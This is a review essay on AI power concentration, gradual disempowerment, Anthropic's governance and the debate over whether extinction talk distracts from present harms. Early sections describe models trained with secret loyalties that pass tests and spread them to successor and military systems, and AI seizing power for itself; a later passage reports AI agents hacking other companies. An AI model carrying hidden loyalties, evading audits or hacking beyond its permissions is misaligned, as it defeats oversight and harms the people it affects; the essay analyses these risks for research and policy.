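Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could concentrate power. In one, an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader. A president who replaced soldiers and civil servants with such systems would no longer depend on people who might refuse an unlawful order.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. An engineer or executive might train a model to behave normally in every test but serve one person's interests when it mattered. If that model later helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, including to military systems that the army had bought without knowing about it.

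A small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than any other at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. This is most likely if AI takes over AI research, because a company could then improve its models very quickly while only a few insiders knew what the models could do.

The calculation about the 500 people also shows why training matters. Soldiers decide for themselves to some extent, but copies of one model may all act the same way. Training a million copies to refuse to help with a coup would provide a strong defence, while training them to obey would remove the protection that comes from soldiers being able to refuse. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to assist coups, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies instead of a few leaders.

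*AI-Enabled Coups* describes the danger of people using AI to seize power as much more neglected than that of AI systems seizing power for themselves. If this is right, any crowding out took place partly within AI safety, where researchers had paid less attention to AI that obeys the wrong person than to AI that disobeys. The two subjects overlap, however. In the online discussion of the paper, one participant argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it, which would make it easier for the AI to seize power for itself. Research on detecting hidden goals would help against both dangers.

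### Losing influence without a coup

People can lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. Companies therefore have to please customers to sell things and treat workers well enough to get work done. Governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers.

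If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have less need to do any of this. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits, as some states live on oil, would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept humans in charge of important decisions would lose business to companies that let AI make those decisions faster. Workers and employers would also invest less in human skills they expected AI to replace, so AI would replace them sooner. Kulveit and his colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Acemoglu and his co-authors have a similar concern, that firms expecting AGI will stop designing tools for workers.

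People might try to use their votes to protect their economic position. But companies that gained from replacing them could spend some of the profits on changing laws and public opinion, and the new laws would let them earn more. Kulveit and his colleagues thus connect market power with political influence much as the AI Now researchers do, but they differ from both those researchers and Brynjolfsson on who ends up in control. In the Turing Trap, the owners of machines gain the power that workers lose. Kulveit and his colleagues think the owners could lose power too, because AI systems would make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to supervise.

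People could lose economic power in relative or absolute terms. In a relative loss, they stay rich but have less and less say over the economy. In an absolute loss, they cannot afford food or land because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. Money alone would not prevent the relative loss. According to Hanna and Bender, Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of access to AGI, which he calls "universal basic compute". That share would not give anyone a say in how the systems worked or who owned them.

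Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and his colleagues describe feedback that worsens each problem but none that restrains it, so in their scenarios society slides towards disaster without strikes, protests or a change of government. The Hollywood screenwriters' strike supports this objection, although Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that it worked because studios still needed writers. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. People have a good chance of stopping the process if they resist while employers and governments still depend on them, and a much worse chance afterwards.

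### Does this research overlook the companies?

AI Now Institute researchers think it is a mistake to focus on judging individual AI systems or "evaluating the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds". They would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society. Their criticism could easily apply to *AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment*, although they did not direct it at either. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, explains how an executive might subvert an army in future, but not the terms on which that executive's company sells software to a hospital today. Jedlička, writing about gradual scenarios, likewise observes that seven large technology companies and a handful of others already control leading AI research.

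The complaint fairly describes what these papers cover, but it would be evidence of crowding out only if their authors would otherwise have studied today's companies, which seems unlikely for most of them. Researchers who took up the subject because they worried about very capable AI would more probably have worked on controlling it. Competition lawyers have continued to study technology companies, and the AI Now Institute itself published a report on those companies' power in 2023.

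The expectation of AGI has probably increased research on political takeover. Such research did not strictly depend on that expectation, since Jack Schwartz warned of AI-backed dictatorship in 1987, and in 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz discussed the gains from AI going to a small group. But secret loyalties and exclusive access are urgent topics only for people who think AI may soon be able to run an army or a laboratory. Some of this work is also useful to people who doubt that. A method for detecting whether a model secretly favours its maker's interests could reveal a plot to seize power, or a shopping assistant that steers customers towards its owner's products.

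### Anthropic's shares

A company that Anthropic's founders control holds a single share that carries more votes than all of the public's shares combined. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic had to file before selling shares describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote between them | Yes |
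| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

Three of the seven directors are elected by general vote, and the trust chooses the other four. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders would keep their votes even if they gave away 98 percent of their shares, and that each has pledged to give away 80 percent. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's.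 The founders' share expires after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

This looks like an obvious case of concentrated power, but what researchers should study in it depends on which meaning they have in mind.

Someone studying market power would learn more from Anthropic's owners without votes than from its founders' votes. Unequal voting rights are common, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, and that five of the seven companies in the private share sale already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to pay for it, and has bought about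 $1 billion of stock. Google also sells a rival model, Gemini. If a customer switches from Gemini to Anthropic's Claude and Anthropic makes $100 in profit, $13.40 of that in effect belongs to Google, which gives Google slightly less reason to cut its prices. Researchers could study whether these shareholdings have affected prices, and whether suppliers offer Anthropic's smaller competitors the same terms.

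These connections could also spread losses. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026), a discussion with three researchers, warns in its introduction that people who own no AI shares would still bear some of the risk of a downturn. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has put pressure on Anthropic.

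A study of influence over research and policy might start with the shares that Anthropic and its founders plan to give away. Anthropic put about 847 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and each founder holds about 240 million. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, the fund's shares were worth about $75 billion and the founders' pledges about $120 billion. Selling that many shares could lower the price, and the founders have not said that the money will go to research. Still, even a small fraction of it could make them among the largest funders of work on AI and society. A researcher could check whether grant recipients criticise Anthropic less than similar researchers without grants, and whether applicants avoid subjects such as the market power of AI companies. If so, the successful pursuit of AGI could increase total research on AI's effects while discouraging work on some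 of the most important questions.

For the study of political takeover, who can give orders to Anthropic's most capable models matters more than the percentages. A researcher following Davidson and colleagues would ask whether one executive could have engineers train a model with a secret loyalty, who would notice, and whether the trustees could send in their own auditors. The trustees' voting rights may be too slow to help, since replacing directors would do little after a plot has succeeded. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has explicit authority to halt a release.

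However, formal authority may not survive a crisis. OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

Giving Anthropic's founders extra votes can also look either protective or dangerous. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, published by The Information, cites two people familiar with the plan who said the votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. That could allow the founders to hold back a profitable model they considered unsafe, but it would also remove shareholders as a check if the founders themselves became the danger. Kulveit and his colleagues would also ask how many of the company's decisions its founders and directors still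 understand, given that Anthropic's AI agents already produce more text than its employees can read.

Researchers can examine this structure in detail because American law requires companies to disclose it before they sell shares to the public. They know about the powers of OpenAI's safety committee from the company's agreement with California's attorney general. Much else stays private, and the tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that this makes it very hard to know how well such companies are governed. For research on the power of AI companies, access to documents may be scarcer than money or staff, and abandoning AGI as a goal would not make companies publish those documents.

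## Social harms and the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts

Some critics think that AI companies strengthen their position by warning that AI could kill everyone. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, said in October 2026 that the heads of these companies advertise unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby for the right to police themselves, which helps them avoid liability under existing laws. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she calls this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. This is a version of the distraction argument, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from the harm AI does now.

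### The argument in 2023 and 2026

The distraction argument spread in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

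In June the editors of the journal Nature replied in an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes their claim that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The editors also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion. Also in June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, compared extinction warnings to a ghost story that diverted attention from the problems regulation needs to solve. In October Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones redirects money and legislators' attention. Her claim is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can count grants and bills.

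Some executives agreed with the critics. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Aidan Gomez, whose company sells language models to businesses, considered these debates a poor use of the public's "mind space". Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, also wanted attention on current problems. A company's interests don't settle who is right, because an executive might exaggerate the danger of AI to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation.

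The argument returned in September 2026. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) traces the new debate to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Coxon put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support.

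Two days later, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes AI-caused extinction as a story that the industry itself has imposed.

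Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a more moderate version of the argument in a November interview with Axios (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He said that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse but that there were a thousand other things to worry about too. Like Brynjolfsson, he wants governments to encourage augmentation over automation, and he fears that nobody will discuss this if everyone is panicking about extinction. His argument requires only that attention is limited and that extinction is getting too much of it, so it could hold even if the risk is real and the executives are sincere. The interview offers a little evidence for each side, since Axios asked about existential risk first but then let Mollick talk mostly about jobs, schools and management.

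A person can distrust AI companies without accepting the distraction argument. Samrat X and Sharma think that the companies' leaders may be trying to fool the public and that AI may kill everyone. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats the danger of catastrophe as a reason to take power away from the companies, whether or not extinction is likely.

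### Does fear of extinction attract investment?

Newspaper versions of the distraction argument rarely explain how the distraction happens. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as a philosophical argument with two premises. One is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
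- it lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of catastrophe has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter asking for a pause, so the paper is not from a neutral group. Their reconstruction is also slightly unfair to the critics because it lists the four effects together, while a critic needs only one of them to be real and to take something away from work on present harms.

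Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose, but they see no evidence that fear of extinction attracted it. They think ChatGPT more plausibly caused both the investment and the fear. They add that some warnings concern the misuse of fairly specialised tools, for example to design biological weapons, and that such warnings do little to make AI seem all-powerful.

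The critics' best reply is that a warning can also work as advertising, because an investor who hears that a product might take over the world may conclude that it can at least automate work such as accounting. Events in 2026 give this idea little support. Lennard mentions that AI shares fell in the days around the executives' warnings, when they should have risen if the warnings worked as advertising. But one bad week on the stock market could have many causes, and Anthropic's share sale set a record two months later, so the warnings do not seem to have frightened investors for long.

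Even if fear did attract investment, research on social harms would not necessarily have lost funding. Most of that money, like other money for AGI, would probably never have paid for a study of hiring software. The investment could still increase the harms themselves. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and to accept its mistakes. That is a serious objection to hype, but it does not show that fear of extinction distracts people from these harms.

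### Executives and self-regulation

Swoboda and colleagues agree that AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but they reject the claim that talk of extinction made them prominent. Academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, while usually playing down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues think AI executives are prominent because they were already rich and powerful, and that fear of catastrophe strengthens the case for regulating them.

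A critic could answer that executives can exaggerate one danger while playing down another. A company might warn a parliament that superintelligence could escape human control while denying in court that its chatbot played any part in a customer's suicide. The warning would make the company look responsible and give its leaders a reason to be consulted when politicians wrote the rules.

Something like this happened on 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay, when leaders of the largest AI companies met President Trump at the White House and agreed to voluntary standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies said they would work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behaved as intended, and try to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives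 sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a description of the agreement as "morally binding", which suggests that it has little legal force. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

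Executives warned of catastrophe and then helped write rules for themselves, and the published commitments were about controlling AI systems rather than about wages or discrimination. This is the best recent evidence for what Gebru describes.

It is less clear that the warnings gave them this influence. Greg Brockman, who represented OpenAI at the meeting, had donated $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Executives with that kind of access have little need to warn of human extinction to get a meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported that their own AI agents had hacked into other companies, so the promise about hacking addressed something that had already happened.

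To show that talk of catastrophe displaced other concerns, a critic would have to argue that this administration would otherwise have passed stricter rules on subjects such as automated hiring. That seems unlikely, because Trump had withdrawn the previous government's measures on discrimination long before the executives' essays and replies. So the agreement may well be an example of regulatory capture but not of distraction.

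### What companies choose to talk about

Swoboda and colleagues found limited evidence that companies steer public discussion towards future risks. They cite Google's response in February 2024 to biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pictures "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline for further testing. They also cite a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which they think suggests that the company wants less discussion of every kind of harm. They add that frightening people about the future would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people tend to demand more of it.

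The two examples are weak evidence, however. Pichai was responding to a public scandal, and any company in that position would have had to discuss the harm. A company could also stop its employees from reporting specific faults and still be happy for its chief executive to discuss superintelligence in general terms. The objection about risk is stronger. By late September 2026, 73 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. If the executives' warnings were meant to keep the public calm about AI, they weren't working.

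The timing that made Lennard suspicious has another explanation. Coxon's resignation set off the debate, and Amodei's first response was to an employee who had just accused the company of endangering everyone. A better test would compare what executives said in speeches, advertisements and meetings with legislators over several years. If they began talking about extinction whenever a bill on present harms was close to passing, and not at other times, Lennard's suspicion would be much more convincing.

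### What governments have done

The claim about politicians is the easiest of the four to check, because governments publish their laws. Swoboda and colleagues relied on evidence up to 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Concern about other risks therefore helped to defeat a bill on catastrophic ones, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if talk of catastrophe distracted politicians from other harms.

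Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests, and had told federal agencies to protect people from discrimination by AI. Revoking it removed the basis for both. If fear of catastrophe were displacing concern about discrimination, the rules on powerful models should have survived while the protections against discrimination disappeared. Since both were lost, it seems more likely that the government disliked regulation. A researcher who counted only the lost protections could easily mistake this for crowding out.

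International AI summits are more likely to show displacement, since a two-day meeting has time for only a limited number of subjects. At the first, the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies have as much influence as a summit of world leaders, but they may not.

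Later summits dropped "safety" from their titles. Paris held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with the future of work as one of its main themes, and New Delhi held the AI Impact Summit a year later under the motto of people, planet and progress. Jobs and inclusion therefore gained room on the programme as catastrophe lost it, as one would expect if catastrophe had been taking up some of that room. But investment also gained a great deal of attention, so researchers on discrimination had to share the room left by talk of extinction with people selling data centres. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce about €109 billion of private spending on AI in France.

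Britain's AI Safety Institute is the most explicit case of a government dropping work on a social harm. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This looks like displacement, because the institute gave up one subject and kept the more dramatic ones.

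The dates don't fit the distraction argument very well, though. Britain set up the institute in November 2023, when ministers were talking about extinction more than at any other time, yet its plans included the effects of AI on society. The government dropped bias from the institute's remit when the political mood had turned towards growth and national security and the word "safety" was going out of fashion. Fear of hackers and terrorists may have displaced concern about bias, but governments feared both before anyone expected superintelligence.

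California's legislature passed laws on both catastrophic risks and harm to vulnerable users in its 2025 session. On 29 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later he signed another for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine.

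These laws do not rule out distraction, since the legislature might have passed a stronger chatbot law if it had spent no time on catastrophic risks. That October Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. But he objected that its restrictions on businesses were too broad, not that catastrophic risks should come first. To show distraction in California, a researcher would need to find a bill on present harms that failed because its committee time, staff or sponsors' effort went to catastrophic risks instead.

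### From influence to distraction

The remaining premise is that the four effects would amount to distraction. Swoboda and colleagues answer that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, so one subject can gain without another losing. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator might have to choose between making developers remove biased material from their training data and making them test whether a model will shut down when ordered to. Removing the biased material could help job applicants a lot without helping to control a superintelligence.

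Critics could build on that concession. In a July 2023 article about extinction for the magazine Noema, four AI researchers suggested how a small trade-off might grow. People have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about what deserves it. If a few prominent scientists talk about extinction, journalists ask other scientists about it, and legislators then ask their advisers. Attention could concentrate on extinction this way even if nobody intended to neglect anything else. But the researchers were worried mainly about attention to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and their explanation doesn't establish whether talk of extinction takes attention from biased software or from those other subjects.

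Some distraction might also be justified. The philosopher Huw Price accuses Nature's editors of ignoring a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can dismiss it. As a crude comparison, Price points to commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and says a technology that could kill everyone should be at least that safe. Price also thinks sensible regulation has to deal with both present and future harm.

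If Price is right, governments shouldn't dismiss the risk of extinction, but the rule doesn't determine how much time they should spend on it. That depends on how much difference the time makes. Suppose a committee can hold only one more hearing. A hearing on chatbots would lead to rules that prevent 20 suicides. A hearing on superintelligence would cut by one in 100 million the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, saving 80 lives on average. The committee should choose the hearing on superintelligence. But if the reduction is only one in a billion, that hearing would save 8 lives on average, and the committee should choose the one on chatbots. Nobody can estimate a reduction that small with any confidence. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed neural networks, told the BBC that Coxon's 10 percent was not unreasonable but that "nobody really knows how to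 give a sensible estimate".

### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, none of whom could take part twice. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

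Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introductory text. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

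Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant the impact would be if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered their predictions, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards. If all 69 predictions were false, about three would still pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. To allow for the number of tests, Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce a result.

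| Effect of reading about existential risk on | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
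| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read headlines about existential risk thought AI was more capable of causing it. They did not become less worried about AI's capability to do immediate harm, and in the first experiment they became slightly more worried. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

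One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that the result should not be dismissed for missing it. However, the effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each participant about every harm instead of one at random. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect there was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely but a smaller fall remains plausible. The third experiment also had no British participants, so it cannot show whether the earlier result came mostly from Britain.

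The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people promptly stop caring about discrimination. They are much weaker evidence about the distraction argument as critics usually make it, partly because the ratings didn't require participants to choose between harms. Someone can rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten, but a foundation with one grant left cannot fund work on both. Ranking harms is closer to the foundation's decision, and the first two experiments included rankings, but the published test of distraction uses only the ratings.

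Participants also read extra headlines about extinction, whereas critics worry that such headlines replace others. If a newspaper prints a story about superintelligence instead of one about a welfare agency's faulty software, its readers don't learn about the software. A study would come closer to measuring that loss if it compared people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate risks, rather than with people who read nothing.

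The people who decide what research gets done are not much like the participants. A programme officer at a foundation may spend years among colleagues who talk about extinction, and may consider their own career as well as the evidence. The manager of an AI laboratory has to consider what will sell. We can learn very little about how either would spend a budget from people's responses to five headlines in an online survey. By 2024 most participants, including the control group, had probably heard about extinction anyway, and any distraction caused by the previous year's coverage would already have affected all of them.

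### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald collected some of the first data on whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. He works on AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people worried about existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his work for much of their case that attention to present harms had not fallen.

Grunewald looked at Google searches from January 2022 onwards. After interest in existential risk jumped in the spring of 2023, searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and most of the prominent critics stayed level or increased. Interest in AI as a whole was also growing, so he used a statistical model to separate its effect from the effect of interest in existential risk. In the model, general interest in AI affects searches for both existential risk and a topic such as algorithmic bias, and searches for existential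 risk can directly affect searches for that topic.

Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk, which was fairly large for the period, went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1, and the uncertainty range only just excluded zero. This is weak evidence of a very small distraction effect on the subject closest to the critics' concerns.

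The model is weak, as Grunewald admits. It assumes that nothing else affects searches for both existential risk and the other topic. But when newspapers covered the extinction statement, they often quoted critics such as Emily Bender, and readers then looked up both. The model would count this as interest in existential risk increasing interest in Bender, although readers may have learned nothing about the harms she studies. A copyright lawsuit in a week with little news about extinction would produce the opposite error.

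Grunewald also found that critics of the industry gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before, and that several of their organisations received larger grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, or about $443,000 a year, compared with about $114,000 a year from a grant in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slower decline, because foundations often take many months to decide on a grant, and some of these decisions may have begun before the extinction debate did. The grants might also have been larger without that debate.

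Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction. He thought that people who agreed on how likely extinction was would mostly agree on how much attention it deserved. That is probably too optimistic, since two people who agree that the risk is 1 percent can still disagree about whether a hearing or a research grant would reduce it.

### Which warnings move people

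*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI were most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers, who wanted the public to demand stronger AI policy, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

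For each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. They saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. Unlike the ratings in the headline experiments, this method forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything as very important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which did well however they were worded. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though it reached fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Inequality and mental health also did fairly badly, although much of mental health's low score came from one unpopular message about an AI therapist. Messages about present harms therefore don't always do better than messages about future ones, and people seem to respond most to harm that could affect their own household.

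Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google searches. Few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. These reports seem to have interested more people in regulating AI than years of warnings about human extinction.

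These findings make it unlikely that, up to 2025, fear of extinction was displacing public worries about jobs or children. They also complicate the usual picture of the two sides, because Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously and still recommend talking about jobs and children, which they think will build support for measures against catastrophe as well. A critic might reasonably fear that such campaigners will lose interest in jobs once they get the law they want, but until then they would be drawing attention to the subjects the critic cares about.

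The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether they signed anything, and it did not measure whether a message about extinction made people care less about jobs. In focus groups, people worried about their own jobs often thought it was their responsibility to retrain and did not see a political problem. Researchers ran the test almost a year before Coxon resigned and the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown, and extinction may have become a more persuasive subject since.

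Public opinion may also matter less than either side assumes. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters do not rank an issue highly, lobbyists, officials and institutions largely decide what happens. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. Concern about extinction could therefore distract a few hundred officials, funders and laboratory managers even if everyone else kept worrying about work and children, and neither the headline experiments nor the message test would detect this.

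## The case that near-term and long-term work support each other

The distraction argument treats work on future catastrophe and work on present harms as rivals, but some researchers reply that the two can help each other. If they are right, a law prompted by fear of superintelligence might also protect job applicants, and growth in one kind of work might lead to more of the other. At least some organisations worry about both. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present harms, says it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence and AGI get too much attention.

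### Proposals for a truce

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divides AI experts into presentists, who want to focus on AI that exists now or will soon, and futurists, who want to focus on AI that could transform the world. Many futurists believe that future lives matter as much as present ones, and look for anything that might affect a great many of them. Baum points out that for them AI competes with causes such as nuclear war and global warming. A futurist who lost interest in superintelligence would probably not take up racial bias in criminal sentencing instead, which is a reason to doubt that work on superintelligence displaces much work on bias.

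Baum would rather distinguish people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who want to benefit society could then work together to make that goal normal among AI researchers, improve policy, and solve technical problems common to all AI. As an example of such technical work, Baum cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on preventing accidents. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it and now heads Anthropic, said at the time that its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI.

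Baum expects a norm of caring about society to last, so that researchers who worry about self-driving cars today will worry about whatever comes next. Some may also become futurists once they think about future generations. A presentist could object that this treats concern about discrimination partly as a way to recruit people to another cause. The norm also needs time to spread, and it will do little about a superintelligence that arrives before then.

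Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, give near-term and long-term researchers reasons to read each other's work. Today's policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes, so people worried about distant risks should care about them. People working on privacy or bias could use long-term researchers' forecasts. For example, a regulator writing rules for software that sorts job applications would benefit from knowing that employers may soon let AI conduct the interviews.

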